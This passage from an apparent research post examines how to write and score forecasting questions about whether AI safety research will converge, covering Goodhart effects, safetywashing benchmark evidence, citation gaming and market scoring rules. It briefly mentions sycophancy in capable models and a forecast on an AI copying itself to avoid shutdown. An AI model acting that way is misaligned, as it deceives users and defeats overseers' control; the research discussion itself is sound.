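The ambiguity check covers whether the question defines every key term, gives each date a year and time zone, and distinguishes "at least 50%" from "more than 50%". It also includes a search for unexpected technicalities and a score from 0 to 100 on whether ten people reading the question and its source would broadly agree. The resolvability check covers whether the source is free, can be opened by the agent now, and has a 99% probability of existing at the resolution date. A person should also be able to find the answer within ten minutes.

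To test the results, an expert forecaster resolved 100 of the questions by hand and judged that three should be annulled. From this, Bosse and colleagues estimate an annulment rate of 3.9%, with a 95% interval from 1.1% to 8.4%. They put Metaculus' historical rate at about 8%.

This is impressive for an automatic system, but it's weak evidence that the questions are better than human ones, because the interval includes 8% and the Metaculus questions covered different subjects and periods. Outside forecasters who rated 149 of the generated questions rejected 12, also about 8%, as ambiguous or otherwise flawed. Annulment also misses some failures. The student-debt market would count as a success by this measure because it had a clear answer.

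All three annulments were due to unavailable data. A US government shutdown stopped data collection in one case, and the permitted sources didn't publish the necessary figures in the other two. So the sources caused more problems than the definitions did. The automatic resolver also missed two of the three annulments, so a platform that used it without human checks would underestimate its annulment rate.

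The checks should carry over to slow questions about a research field, but the 3.9% figure probably won't. The team generated its questions around the start of October 2025, and all were due by the end of December. Most were about policy, markets, diplomacy and court cases, and none of the twelve topic groups was about research. A question about convergence might run for three years, which gives its source far more time to disappear.

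A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Two of the three failures were there from the start, while the shutdown was an accident that could have happened at any time. Suppose 2% of questions begin with a bad source, and another 1% lose theirs in every quarter. After twelve quarters the annulment rate would be

1 − 0.98 × 0.99¹² = 13%.

The 1% is based on only one shutdown, so the true figure could be several times higher or lower. Many questions about convergence would also fail the filter, since nobody can classify a year of conference papers in ten minutes. They could pass if someone else promised to publish the count.

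### Rewriting the naive question

The versions below revise the question *Will AI safety research converge on one paradigm by 2030?* Each version fixes one problem and keeps the earlier fixes.

1. Field: *Will technical research on frontier AI risks and misalignment converge on one paradigm by 2030?* This leaves out work on fairness and policy, but "converge" and "paradigm" are as vague as before.
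2. Categories: *Will one of the conference-paper tracker's 17 safety subdomains dominate this research by 2030?* A fixed list replaces "paradigm". Another list might give another answer, but forecasters now know which one applies.
3. Threshold: *Will one of the 17 subdomains account for at least 40% of this research in 2029?* Compared with interpretability's 28%, this would be a big change without being absurd, and using a full year rules out brief spikes.
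4. Source: *Will one of the 17 subdomains account for at least 40% of the safety papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS in 2029, according to the tracker on March 31, 2030?* The exact date matters because sources revise their figures. Astral Codex Ten recounts how Kalshi resolved a market on the Oscars' audience from the first number in the New York Times, which published a higher one the next day. People who had bet on the correct number lost.
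5. A vanished source: *If the tracker has no complete count for 2029 on that date, a research group that the question names will run the tracker's archived prompts on the conferences' official lists and publish the result by June 30, 2030.* Manifold's *SOAI#10* has a simpler fallback. If the State of AI Report doesn't grade one of its own predictions by the end of 2026, the market's creator will ask "Anthropic's best model" to do it. That is much better than nothing, although people could disagree about which model is best.
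6. A renamed or split agenda: *Every paper gets its label from the definitions archived on the opening day.* If researchers start calling interpretability "model biology", their papers still count as interpretability. If the tracker's developers divide it in two, the group in version 5 makes its own count with the old list. Papers that fit none of the 17 definitions go into "other", which counts towards the total but can't win.
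7. A tie: *The largest subdomain must also be at least ten percentage points ahead of the next.* Without this rule, two rival agendas with 40% each would produce a Yes, which is nearly the opposite of one paradigm. The lead across all the tracker's years is 8.6 points. Exactly 40% and exactly ten points are both enough, without rounding.
8. Annulment: *The platform annuls the question only if there are fewer than 500 safety papers, or if nobody has published a valid count by June 30, 2030.* In every other case it resolves Yes or No.

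If "other" grows very large, it is better to resolve the question No than to annul it, even though the list would then be out of date. Annulment would remove the cases where the field has converged on something new. Suppose there is an 18% chance that a listed agenda meets the conditions, a 10% chance that a new one takes over, and a 72% chance of neither. If a takeover led to annulment, the best forecast would be 18/(18 + 72), or 20%, which readers might mistake for the 28% chance of convergence. If a takeover led to No, the best forecast would be 18%, which is at least correct for a title that mentions only listed agendas.

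The final title would be: *In 2029, will one of 17 listed agendas have at least 40% of the safety papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, and a ten-point lead?*

The question no longer measures whether researchers share beliefs or standards, or whether they think the leading agenda is good. It excludes what AI companies do without writing conference papers, and it doesn't cover whether the lead will last beyond 2029. It also can't capture the kind of convergence Kuhn described. If somebody made a spectacular advance in 2028 with a method that fits none of the 17 definitions, and nearly everyone in the field adopted it, the question would resolve No.

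## How proxies lose their meaning, and what several together can show

The question about 17 listed agendas could resolve No even if a breakthrough unites the field, or Yes even if the field remains as divided as ever. So the answer is only evidence about convergence, and the strength of that evidence depends on how often each kind of mistake happens.

Suppose someone gives convergence a 30% chance before the question resolves. They expect a Yes 70% of the time if the field has converged and 20% of the time if it hasn't. The overall chance of a Yes is then 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.35, and the probability of convergence after a Yes is

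0.3 × 0.7 / 0.35 = 0.60.

After a No it is 0.3 × 0.3 / 0.65, or about 0.14. Either answer would change this person's mind a lot.

Now suppose authors start describing many other kinds of work as interpretability, which raises the chance of a false Yes from 20% to 50%. A Yes now raises the probability of convergence only to 37.5%, and a No lowers it to 20%. The criteria haven't changed and the question is just as easy to resolve, but a reader who still thinks a Yes means a 60% probability of convergence will be much too confident that the field has converged.

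Nobody knows these rates precisely, but one can estimate them by running the same count on fields whose history is clear, much as Shwed and Bearman tested their citation method on settled claims. People in those fields weren't reacting to the count, so the rates may be different once people care about it.

### Four Goodhart effects

This problem is usually called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines a Goodhart effect as a collapse in the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy when somebody optimises the proxy, and distinguishes four kinds.

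The *regressional* effect comes from noise. If a proxy equals the goal plus random error, whatever scores highest on the proxy probably also had lucky errors. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. For convergence, the mistake would be to pick the most-cited agenda and treat its citations as a measure of how many researchers support it. If random errors and real differences between agendas are both normally distributed and equally large, an agenda 20 points above average in citations is only about 10 points above average in real support.

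*Embedded Agency* considers this the easiest effect to correct for, because you can use Bayesian reasoning to work out how far to discount a high score. Manheim and Garrabrant consider it unavoidable. Both are right, because you can correct for the average amount of luck but still won't know which agenda was lucky.

Discounting may not be enough if the errors are sometimes enormous. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that if extreme errors are common enough compared with extreme values of the goal, then among the highest scores, a higher score goes with a *lower* true value. Citations might behave like this. *Manipulating Google Scholar Citations and Google Scholar Metrics* (2012) mentions 72 papers that received 5,966 citations in the year after publication, 5,624 of them to one article. The average was 83 citations per paper, but without that article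 it would have been about 5. A question writer can limit the effect of such outliers by capping how many citations any one paper contributes.

The *extremal* effect appears when a proxy leaves the range where people checked it. While a benchmark is hard, a company that reports its score is probably learning something from the test, so wider reporting is a reasonable sign of a shared standard. Once every model scores 99%, reporting the result costs almost nothing and makes the model look safe. All five companies in a question might report the benchmark just when none of them cares about it any more. (Saturation can also reduce reporting, as when OpenAI dropped two saturated tests from its system cards, so it's hard to say in advance which way the error will go.)

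In the *causal* effect, the person using the proxy makes it unreliable by acting on it. Manheim and Garrabrant imagine someone who uses a model of wind speeds to decide where to build windmills, then builds so many that they change the wind. Similarly, a funder might notice that in fields with a shared approach, one agenda accounts for a large share of the papers, and pay for 200 more papers on its favourite agenda. That agenda's share would go up, but no longer because researchers had chosen the agenda for themselves.

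The *adversarial* effect involves other people pursuing their own goals. In the standard story, which may not be true, British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras, so people started breeding them. Similarly, an author who wants a grant for interpretability can add the word to an abstract about something else. This makes a count of interpretability papers wrong, even though the author doesn't want to mislead forecasters and may never have heard of the question.

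These effects often come together. The funder who pays for interpretability papers also gives other authors a reason to relabel theirs.

### Evidence of relabelling and gaming

The best-known evidence about relabelling in AI safety is a study of benchmarks. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, asked whether safety benchmarks measured anything besides how capable a model was:

1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on a dozen standard tests of knowledge and reasoning.
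2. They combined these into one capability score per model, using the single dimension along which the models differed most. It captured about 71% of the variation.
3. They calculated the rank correlation between this score and each safety benchmark.

Around half of the safety benchmarks correlated closely with capability or with the computing power used in training. MT-Bench, which Ren and colleagues treated as a test of alignment with human preferences, had a correlation of 0.79 with capability, higher than the average correlation of about 0.68 among the capability tests themselves. Tests of bias and calibration correlated much less with capability, and more capable models did worse on sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

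If five companies had all reported MT-Bench scores in 2024, they would mostly have been comparing their models' capabilities, even though they might have seemed to share a safety standard. When a benchmark correlates highly with capability, its adoption is weak evidence that companies agree about safety. The benchmark can still be useful, since some safety problems may shrink as models improve.

Ren and colleagues suggest three reasons why capability research gets called safety research. People assume that whatever a safety team publishes is safety work, companies want to look responsible, and researchers frame their proposals to suit grantmakers. These reasons are plausible, and the study shows that relabelling would be easy. It doesn't show that relabelling is common, because it doesn't count how often any of the three happens.

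These results are also dated. The models included Llama 2 and Llama 3, and companies have since replaced many of their tests, so the "half" shouldn't be applied to the system cards of 2026. In more recent data from the conference-paper tracker, a much smaller share of safety papers had a verified link to a safety organisation or funder in 2026 than in 2019. This drop is consistent with outsiders relabelling their work, but also with outsiders becoming sincerely interested in safety.

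The evidence on citations is more direct, because researchers have inflated the counts themselves as a test. Delgado López-Cózar, Robinson-García and Torres-Salinas (2013), in *The Google Scholar Experiment*, planted false papers to see whether Google Scholar would detect them. It indexed the papers, and the citation counts on its profiles jumped. Ibrahim, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Google Scholar is manipulatable*, posed as a fictional author and bought 50 citations from a company that sells them. Their survey of faculty at highly ranked universities confirmed that Google Scholar is widely used to evaluate scientists, which gives real authors a motive to inflate their counts.

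This matters more when the count is small. If an agenda has 10,000 of a field's 40,000 citations, fifty extra citations would raise its share from 25% to 25.1%. But fifty would be more than enough to settle a bet on whether one student paper gets 10 citations in a year, one of the outcomes in Geodesic's plan.

Paper shares are harder to move. In a year with 1,000 safety papers, interpretability would have 282 at its present share. It would reach the 40% threshold if researchers relabelled 118 other safety papers as interpretability, or if 197 papers from outside the field entered the count under that label. No single author could cause this, but a change in fashion could, especially if grants went with it.

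### Forecasts that change what they predict

A published forecast can itself cause a Goodhart effect if a funder follows it. Suppose interpretability has a 20% chance of reaching the threshold if funders ignore the forecast. If they follow it, every 10 points in the published forecast attract enough money to add 5 points to the true chance. For a forecast *q*, the true chance is then

*p* = 0.2 + 0.5*q*.

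An honest forecast has to equal the event's probability once the forecast is made, so *q* = 0.2/(1 − 0.5) = 0.4, double the probability of 0.2 without the forecast.

Scores don't show whether forecasters helped to bring about the events they predicted. If forecasters assign 40% to events that happen 40% of the time, they are perfectly calibrated, and a proper scoring rule gives them the same score whether or not they influenced the outcomes.

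More than one forecast may be correct. Suppose funders act only when the forecast passes 50%, and their money raises the chance from 20% to 70%. Then 20% and 70% are each correct if everyone believes them. The platform's final forecast could depend on the first few forecasters. A funder who looks for neglected work would have the opposite influence, because a high forecast for interpretability would be a reason to fund something else.

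This is probably a small problem for now. Most of the questions about research agendas described so far had a few dozen forecasters, and a foundation would be unlikely to move millions of dollars because of them. But funders do pay for such forecasts in the hope of using them, as Open Philanthropy did when it commissioned Arb Research's list of forecasting questions. A platform could hide the forecast until the relevant grants had gone out, but then the funder would get nothing for its money.

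### People who can decide the answer

Employees of AI companies often know things that other forecasters don't. If they forecast honestly, readers get a better probability, although anyone who traded against them loses. Employees who can *choose* the outcome are a bigger problem, because they can make their own forecasts come true. The answer may then reflect their choice more than the state of the field.

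One popular question asked whether OpenAI would announce by 30 June 2027 that it had solved the core technical challenges of aligning superintelligence. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) compared it with other questions by how much the answer to each would inform forecasts of AI risk. OpenAI's leaders could settle this question with a press release, whatever its researchers had achieved.

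The draft question about shared evaluations gives companies more lopsided power over the outcome. Any one of the three could cause a No by leaving a table out of a report, because a Yes requires all three to report the same tests. Barring the companies' employees from forecasting removes the motive to do this to win a bet, but a company could still have other reasons.

Deliberate manipulation is unlikely when little money is at stake. If someone spends $200 on Yes shares at $0.30 each, they get about 667 shares, which pay $667 if the question resolves Yes. If the original price was fair, forcing a Yes gains them at most $467 on average. That is too little to justify getting 118 authors to relabel their papers, or risking a job at an AI company. On Manifold they would win only mana, and on Metaculus only a better score. For a question that counts conference papers, manipulation by bettors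 is probably a smaller risk than losing the data source.

Cheating is sometimes easy. One person can write the blog post that resolves a question, or find friends to supply the last few upvotes. A company that wants to advertise its agenda as the industry standard can also have a large stake in the result without betting anything. But for most questions about convergence, ordinary career incentives seem likely to do much more damage than cheating.

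### Hidden audits and late choices

*Building less-flawed metrics* (Manheim, 2023) lists ways to make a measure harder to game. The simplest is to imagine, before using the measure, how people would exploit it. Several others keep people from knowing exactly what will count. These are awkward for a forecasting question, because forecasters need to know what they are predicting.

A hidden audit partly avoids this conflict. The question still resolves by public criteria, but after the year ends, the resolver also draws 100 papers at random from those that counted as interpretability. Two people read each paper's methods and results, without the title, abstract or keywords, and decide which agenda it belongs to. Authors may know about the audit, but they can't know which papers it will include.

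Suppose the official share is 40% and the readers decide that 25 of the 100 sampled papers belong to other safety agendas. The corrected share is then 30%, with a margin of error from roughly 27% to 33%, assuming no interpretability papers were given other labels. The question still resolves Yes, since changing the rules afterwards would be unfair to forecasters, but everyone else can use the audit to judge how seriously to take that result.

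The other approach is to choose the measure late. A question writer could publish five complete sets of criteria and let a public lottery, held after the year ends, decide which one resolves the question. If each has a 30% chance of a Yes, then so does the whole question. Someone who managed to force one of them to Yes would raise the overall chance only to

0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.44.

On the $200 bet, this would cut the expected gain from manipulation from $467 to about $93.

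Manheim acknowledges that random choices can seem unfair, and that choosing a measure after the fact gives the person who chooses an opportunity for corruption. The five sets of criteria should therefore be public, and the writer shouldn't control the draw. People also work out what a secret audit looks for, so its second round will need some new checks. Another drawback for readers is that the lottery would make the headline probability an average over five different events. It's better to have people forecast all five and use the lottery only to decide which forecasts earn a score or a payout.

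### Combining several proxies

If one measure is easy to distort, a forecaster can use several. Suppose two proxies each have a 70% chance of resolving Yes if the field has converged and a 20% chance if it hasn't. If their errors are independent, both resolve Yes 49% of the time with convergence and 4% of the time without it. Starting from a 30% probability of convergence, one Yes raises it to 60% and two raise it to 84%.

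This improvement depends heavily on the proxies' errors being independent. Suppose the proxies are an agenda's share of papers and its share of job adverts. Suppose also that there is some chance, whether or not researchers have converged, that one large funder will spend so much on the agenda that both proxies resolve Yes. Otherwise their errors are independent, and each proxy on its own is exactly as reliable as before.

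| Chance that the funder decides both | Both Yes with convergence | Both Yes without it | Probability of convergence after two Yeses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 49% | 4% | 84% |
| 5% | 49% | 7% | 74% |
| 10% | 50% | 11% | 66% |
| 15% | 51% | 15% | 59% |

In the last row, two Yeses are slightly weaker evidence than one, because the second Yes makes it more likely that the funder was behind both. A split result would be better evidence, at 64%, because a No from either proxy rules out the flood of money. Two Noes still reduce the probability to about 6% in every row. So the common funder mainly weakens the evidence from two Yeses, the result people would be most excited about.

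Manheim and Garrabrant give a similar example from schools. Two test scores may be correlated because both reflect what students know. If a teacher trains general test-taking skills, both scores can go up, but the correlation between them is likely to weaken.

The lesson is to choose proxies with different causes, even if some of them are less accurate on their own. Manheim warns that adding measures does little good if people can exploit them all in the same way. Testing students in more subjects doesn't help if they cheat on every test. Ten different statistics calculated from abstracts would all be wrong if authors relabelled their abstracts. For convergence, a sensible set might be:

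- An agenda's share of conference papers, which depends on authors, reviewers and grants.
- A private survey of which agenda researchers would choose, where nobody gains from a particular answer.
- Citations between rival agendas, which rise when researchers use each other's work.
- Shared evaluations in safety reports, which depend mostly on decisions inside companies.

These still aren't fully independent. A very large funder could influence what researchers believe as well as what they publish, and excitement about a new model could affect all four.

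The pattern of results is often more informative than a "convergence index" that averages them. If the share of papers passes its threshold while survey responses stay the same, funding or relabelling is a likely explanation. If survey responses change first, researchers may have changed their minds about work that will take two years to appear at a conference. The index would have the same middling value in both cases.

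### Ranking questions by how informative they are

Careful questions take a lot of work to write, so it helps to know which ones would change anyone's mind. The Forecasting Research Institute measures this with the *value of information*. Forecasters estimate the probability of an event, the probability of a more important "ultimate" outcome, and the probability of that outcome if the event happens. These three figures determine their probability for the ultimate outcome if the event doesn't happen.

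A question's value is the share of the researchers' uncertainty that they expect its answer to remove. They measure uncertainty by the Shannon entropy of the two possible outcomes. To get the value, they subtract the average entropy after the answer from the current entropy, then divide by the current entropy. A question scores 0% if its answer would be uninformative and 100% if it would settle the matter.

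In the opening example, the entropy falls from 0.88 bits to an average of 0.72, so the question scores 19%. With relabelling, the average is 0.86 and the score is only 3%. Adding a second, independent proxy to the original one would raise the score to 33%.

McCaslin and colleagues used this measure to test a way of finding good questions. They interviewed 21 experts and three "superforecasters", people with exceptional forecasting records, about events that would change their estimates of the risk of human extinction from AI. They turned the answers into 75 questions, which eight superforecasters rated. The team compared 13 of these questions with ten of the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. Among the questions due by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones.

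The comparison is slightly unfair, because people had written the platform questions for other purposes. Some of the ratings were also snap judgments that took no more than a minute. And the measure records how much forecasters *expect* to change their minds, which nobody can check until the questions resolve. Still, it's striking that the best of the popular questions, on whether OpenAI would announce success in aligning superintelligence, scored just 0.28%. The best interview question scored 6.34%. (Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) is a series of ten questions that grew out of the project.)

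Alignment questions made up 20% of the interview set and 12% of a larger set from the platforms, which suggests that the platforms had been neglecting them. But superforecasters found alignment questions less informative than experts did.

The Institute's study *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* found the same split in more detail. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, mostly superforecasters, for eight weeks in 2023. The groups looked for questions, mostly resolving by 2030, whose answers would change their estimates of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100. The table gives the medians for three questions related to alignment.

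| Event by 2030 | Group | Chance of the event | Risk if it happens | Risk if it doesn't | Value of information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respected alignment researchers change their minds about AI risk | Concerned | 20% | 6% | 32% | 2.43% |
| | Sceptics | 3% | 0.10% | 0.10% | 0.00% |
| A solution to alignment | Concerned | 5% | 2% | 24% | 1.51% |
| | Sceptics | 5% | 0.10% | 0.10% | 0.01% |
| Evidence of misalignment | Concerned | 40% | 20% | 12% | 1.74% |
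| | Sceptics | 1% | 0.25% | 0.15% | 0.05% |

Among the questions due by 2030, the first was the most informative for the concerned group but uninformative for the median sceptic. The sceptics would learn most from a change in superforecasters' views. So both groups cared about what people would come to believe, but differed in whose beliefs they trusted.

This favours asking researchers about their beliefs, at least if the audience already trusts them. Rosenberg and colleagues think people would follow their peers mainly because a change of mind suggests new evidence, although they also consider plain deference. But if researchers defer to each other, agreement among 50 of them could be little better evidence than the opinion of one, just as two proxies with the same funder can be little better than one.

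None of these percentages can be compared directly with the 19% above. The answer to a question about 2030 gives only limited information about 2100, while a proxy for convergence covers roughly the same years as convergence itself. The study also didn't cover convergence on methods.

A second measure, the *value of discrimination*, is how much the answer to a question would bring two people's views closer together. The study's best question on this measure was whether outside testers would find that an AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. The answer was expected to close only about 5% of the gap between a typical concerned participant and a typical sceptic.

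The answers to some questions would make people disagree more. Suppose two readers both give convergence a 30% chance. One expects a false Yes 20% of the time when methods haven't converged, while the other, who thinks relabelling is common, expects one 50% of the time. After a Yes, they would put the chance of convergence at 60% and 37.5%. After a No, they would put it at 14% and 20%. An audit of the labels would help them more than another forecast, because they disagree about the labels.

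*All forecasting is conditional forecasting* points out that people who disagree often see the world differently, so somebody else's list of questions may leave out what matters most to them. Rosenberg and colleagues also didn't ask how people would react if several surprising things happened together.

McCaslin and colleagues did try this. They gave superforecasters combinations of answers to four questions and asked how likely each combination was and what it would imply about extinction. A writer with four proxies for convergence could do the same with all 16 combinations before spending months on the criteria. If forecasters say they would learn no more from a Yes on both papers and job adverts than from a Yes on papers alone, the writer can drop the job adverts and spend the time on a survey.

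## Too few forecasters, and what can be done

Questions about AI safety research have attracted few forecasters. The five agenda markets on Manifold drew 20 to 31 traders each, and Metaculus' preprint questions drew 31 to 84 forecasters.

The subject seems to be part of the reason. The creator of the five agenda markets also asked whether "yeet" would become a keyword in the programming language Rust, and Accrue's *Markets by tailcalled* lists 78 traders for that market. A market on whether there would be an "AI winter" by 2030 had 127. On Metaculus, 118 people forecast whether a top machine-learning conference would publish an AI-written paper before 2028, but only 11 forecast China's share of AI publications. So people will forecast AI, but they prefer dramatic events to statistics about research.

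Some of the variation in the number of forecasters comes from how long each question was open. The two-year preprint question had 31 forecasters in two months, while the six-year question had 79 in more than four years.

### Why the numbers stay low

Few people know the field. One count put its technical staff at about 600. If one in twenty of them forecast a question, it would have 30 forecasters. A conflict-of-interest rule that barred employees of AI companies would shrink the pool further and exclude many of the best-informed people.

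The questions also take years to resolve, and bettors give up interest while they wait. At 4% interest, $100 in a savings account grows to about $112.50 in three years. Over that period, a Yes share bought at $0.30 beats the savings account only if the chance of Yes is above 34%, and a No share bought at $0.70 does so only if that chance is below 21%. The price could therefore stay at 30% even if every informed trader thought the chance was 22%. An exchange could fix most of this by paying interest on open positions. Mana earns no interest in a bank, but traders who tie it up in a long bet can't use it for bets that resolve next week.

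Forecasting on Metaculus takes people's attention, though it doesn't tie up their money. Someone who forecasts a question about 2030 has to keep returning to it, and won't find out for years whether they are any good at this kind of question.

Having too few traders can also stop a market from working at all. *Designing Prediction Markets* explains that an ordinary exchange needs some people offering to buy and others offering to sell. With few traders, the gap between the best buying and selling prices can become very wide, and someone who knows the price is wrong may have nobody to trade with.

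### Hanson's rule

The economist Robin Hanson proposed a solution in *Combinatorial Information Market Design*, which starts from the weaknesses of two older methods. Betting markets work badly with few traders. Scoring rules work with a single forecaster, but if several people take part, the sponsor has to combine their forecasts.

A market scoring rule combines the two. There is one current probability, and anybody may change it. After the question resolves, each person receives the score of the probability they left minus the score of the one they found. In the logarithmic version, someone who moves the probability of Yes from *p* to *q* gains

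*b* ln(*q*/*p*) if the answer is Yes, and *b* ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*)) if it is No.

The second amount is negative if they raised the probability. The sponsor sets the size of the stakes by choosing the liquidity parameter, *b*. When many people take part, the scores in the middle cancel, and the sponsor pays only for the difference between the first probability and the last. This is why Hanson (2007) says in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* that a group costs no more than an individual.

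Traders experience the rule as a machine that always sells shares, at a price that rises with each purchase. If it has sold *y* Yes shares and *n* No shares, *LOPMM* (2026) gives the cost function as

*C* = *b* ln(*e*^(*y*/*b*) + *e*^(*n*/*b*)),

and a trade costs the change in *C*. If the Natural Abstractions market had used this rule with *b* = 100, a lone trader could have moved it from 13% to 50% by buying 190 Yes shares for 55 units. The table shows what a trader can expect if the true chance is 50%.

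| Price moves | Cost, lost if No | Profit if Yes | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 13% to 50% | 55.4 | 134.7 | 39.7 |
| From 30% to 50% | 33.6 | 51.1 | 8.7 |
| From 45% to 50% | 9.5 | 10.5 | 0.5 |

A trader can profit by correcting a large pricing mistake, but earns almost nothing by correcting a small one. If the market takes three years to resolve and a savings account pays 4% interest, the trader should stop buying at about 44%, because shares bought above that price would earn less than the savings account.

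*Complexity of Combinatorial Market Makers* (2008) gives the sponsor's maximum loss as *b* ln *n* for a market with *n* outcomes that opens at even odds. With two outcomes, that is *b* ln 2, or about 69 units when *b* is 100. A sponsor who opened the same market at 13% could lose 100 × ln(1/0.13), or about 204 units, if the answer was Yes. The sponsor doesn't always pay for corrections, though. If the market opened at 50% and other traders pushed it down to 13%, whatever a trader wins by moving it back to 50% comes from those traders.

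The subsidy has to be fairly large to interest an expert. For the expected gain in the first row to be $1,000, *b* would have to be about 2,520. The sponsor would then risk about $1,750 if the market opened at even odds. The expert would have to stake about $1,400 for years, with a 50% chance of losing it all, and many interpretability experts would reasonably decline.

A better pricing formula won't remove the need for money. *A Utility Framework for Bounded-Loss Market Makers* (2012) compares a broad class of market makers and shows that, for a given maximum loss, none provides more liquidity than the others at every price. Some provide more near even odds, and others near 0% or 100%.

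Manifold's *Maniswap*, for example, describes its market mechanism as a modified version of Uniswap, a cryptocurrency exchange that sets prices from a pool of two assets. In the simplest case, the number of Yes shares in the pool times the number of No shares stays constant, so buying Yes shares makes the remaining ones more expensive. The sponsor can lose at most what they put into the pool. If Manifold's mechanism and Hanson's rule open at even odds with the same maximum loss, moving the price by a point takes more money under Hanson's rule when the price is between about 14% and 86%, and less outside that range. A user's post, *Manifold should do anything other than throwing away excess shares* (2025), adds that Manifold adjusts a parameter when somebody increases the subsidy, so that no shares are wasted.

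Subsidies don't always attract traders. In a comment on the Natural Abstractions market, a user who appears to be its creator, tailcalled, wondered whether subsidising it had been a mistake, since nobody seemed to respond. This was a single play-money market, so it's weak evidence about what $1,750 would do.

### How accurate small crowds have been

A crowd of 30 can still forecast well. The best evidence comes from a set of 111 AI questions that Open Philanthropy commissioned from Metaculus in 2019. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) examined the 69 questions that had resolved by June 2023. Most of those 69 had between 25 and 100 forecasters.

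The average log score was 0.701, where spreading your probability evenly over the whole range scores 0. About 70% of the forecasts scored above 0. But the average for all resolved numerical questions on Metaculus was 2.17, so forecasters did much worse than usual, despite the prize money. The questions may have been harder.

Within this range of crowd sizes, questions with more forecasters didn't score better. Prieto suspects that the crowds were already big enough for extra people to add little, and cites Manifold's claim that calibration stops improving noticeably beyond about 15 traders. There was also no strong evidence that questions with horizons of about two years scored worse than those under a year. These results are encouraging, but they are weak evidence about a crowd of ten or a horizon of six years.

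Forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated computing power and numbers of papers, including the preprint counts above. When they were too optimistic, the result was more likely to fall below their 10th percentile than between the 10th and the 50th. *An examination of Metaculus' resolved AI predictions* found a similar problem in 16 numerical questions, where only two results fell inside the middle half of the forecast, when about eight should have. Both were counts of papers, which is slightly encouraging for questions about paper shares, but the published ranges are still best treated as too narrow.

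In late 2019 and early 2020, Metaculus put AI questions to a mix of its top forecasters and AI safety experts on a separate site. This group did better than the later tournament's forecasters, with an average score of 1.766 on 11 numerical questions, compared with 0.701. The questions were different and 11 is very few, but the result suggests that who takes part matters more than whether there are 30 or 80 participants.

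### Why thirty experts may be worth three

Averaging forecasts works because people's mistakes partly cancel out. They cancel less when people make the same mistakes, as AI safety researchers are prone to do because they share training and forums. Colleagues at one company also see the same unpublished results, and may all have joined because they already believed in its research agenda.

If each of *n* forecasters has equally large errors, and the correlation between any two people's errors is *r*, their average is as accurate as that of

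*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent forecasters. With 30 people and a correlation of 0.3, this comes to 3.1. With 300 people it is still only 3.3. Recruiting from separate communities helps far more. If the 30 came from five groups of six, with a correlation of 0.3 inside each group and none between groups, they would be worth 12 independent forecasters.

Nobody seems to have measured this correlation for forecasts about safety research. The closest evidence concerns AI capabilities. In *Comment on "Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It"*, Josh Rosenberg, who runs the Forecasting Research Institute, admits to being "underwhelmed" by how experts and superforecasters have done on AI benchmarks, because they often underestimated progress. Shared assumptions would tend to push a whole group's errors in the same direction, but so could events that surprised everyone, which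 are harder to guard against.

Agreement among safety researchers is a poor reason to trust a forecast about their own field. A panel for a question on convergence should include some machine learning researchers from outside safety and some generalist forecasters with good track records, even if they know less about each agenda.

### Prizes, panels and earlier answers

Prizes attract attention, but a prize for first place undermines the incentive a proper scoring rule gives people to report what they believe. Someone who believes an event has a 70% chance may do better to report 99%, because a forecast of 70% will lose to a higher one if the event happens. Paying in proportion to the score is safer, as is spreading one contest over dozens of questions so that luck matters less.

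Paying forecasters directly avoids several problems with prediction markets. Rosenberg argues that these markets reward long-run and low-probability forecasts poorly and discourage traders from explaining their reasoning. The $1,750 that a sponsor might lose on one market would pay 35 researchers $50 each for a forecast and a paragraph of reasons, without requiring them to stake anything. However, they would receive the fee whether or not they answered carefully. A sponsor could hold back half until the question resolves and pay it according to the score, but on a question about 2029 the delayed $25 won't motivate many people.

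A sponsor who asks a panel about interpretability's share of papers in 2029 can also ask it about 2027 and 2028. Forecasters then get paid sooner, and the sponsor learns whose forecasts to weight more heavily. But next year's share may be easy to predict from this year's, so doing well on these earlier questions is only modest evidence that a forecaster can spot a change of direction.

The nearest existing example is a pair of surveys in 2025 and 2026, in which hundreds of people predicted AI benchmarks and other indicators a year ahead. An organiser described them in the LessWrong discussion of the 2026 post *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It*. Setting up the 2026 survey took the organiser 18 hours and others perhaps 20 to 60 hours in total. So hundreds of forecasters can be recruited when the questions are quick to answer and the results come soon. But the organiser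 thought it was borderline whether to run the survey again, and worried that people read too much into rankings based on so few questions.

Sometimes a market needs only publicity to attract forecasters. Peter McCluskey, who created the market on expert consensus, used the blog Bayesian Investor to ask for traders and promised more AI markets if trading picked up.

### Scoring people when no answer will come

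Some of the most interesting questions about convergence, such as whether the field has found what Kuhn would have called a paradigm, will never have a clear answer. Forecasters can still be scored on them by comparing their forecasts with each other.

Under *reciprocal scoring*, two groups forecast the same question without communicating, and each person tries to predict the other group's median. If the other group's median is 35% and you said 30%, your penalty is 0.05², or 0.0025. The hope is that people who can't coordinate will aim for the truth because it's the most obvious shared target.

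Scoring each group on how closely it matches the other discourages forecasters from using unusual knowledge. A researcher who has seen unpublished results and believes the chance is 60%, but expects the other group to say 30%, scores best by saying 30%. The method also doesn't penalize shared mistakes. If both groups learned the same wrong lesson from the same forum posts, they will match each other perfectly. This is a serious limitation in a small field with correlated errors, so the two groups should come from different communities.

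The *Bayesian truth serum*, which Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004, is for opinions rather than probabilities. Each person gives an answer and also predicts how many others will give each answer. An answer earns

ln(actual share / average predicted share),

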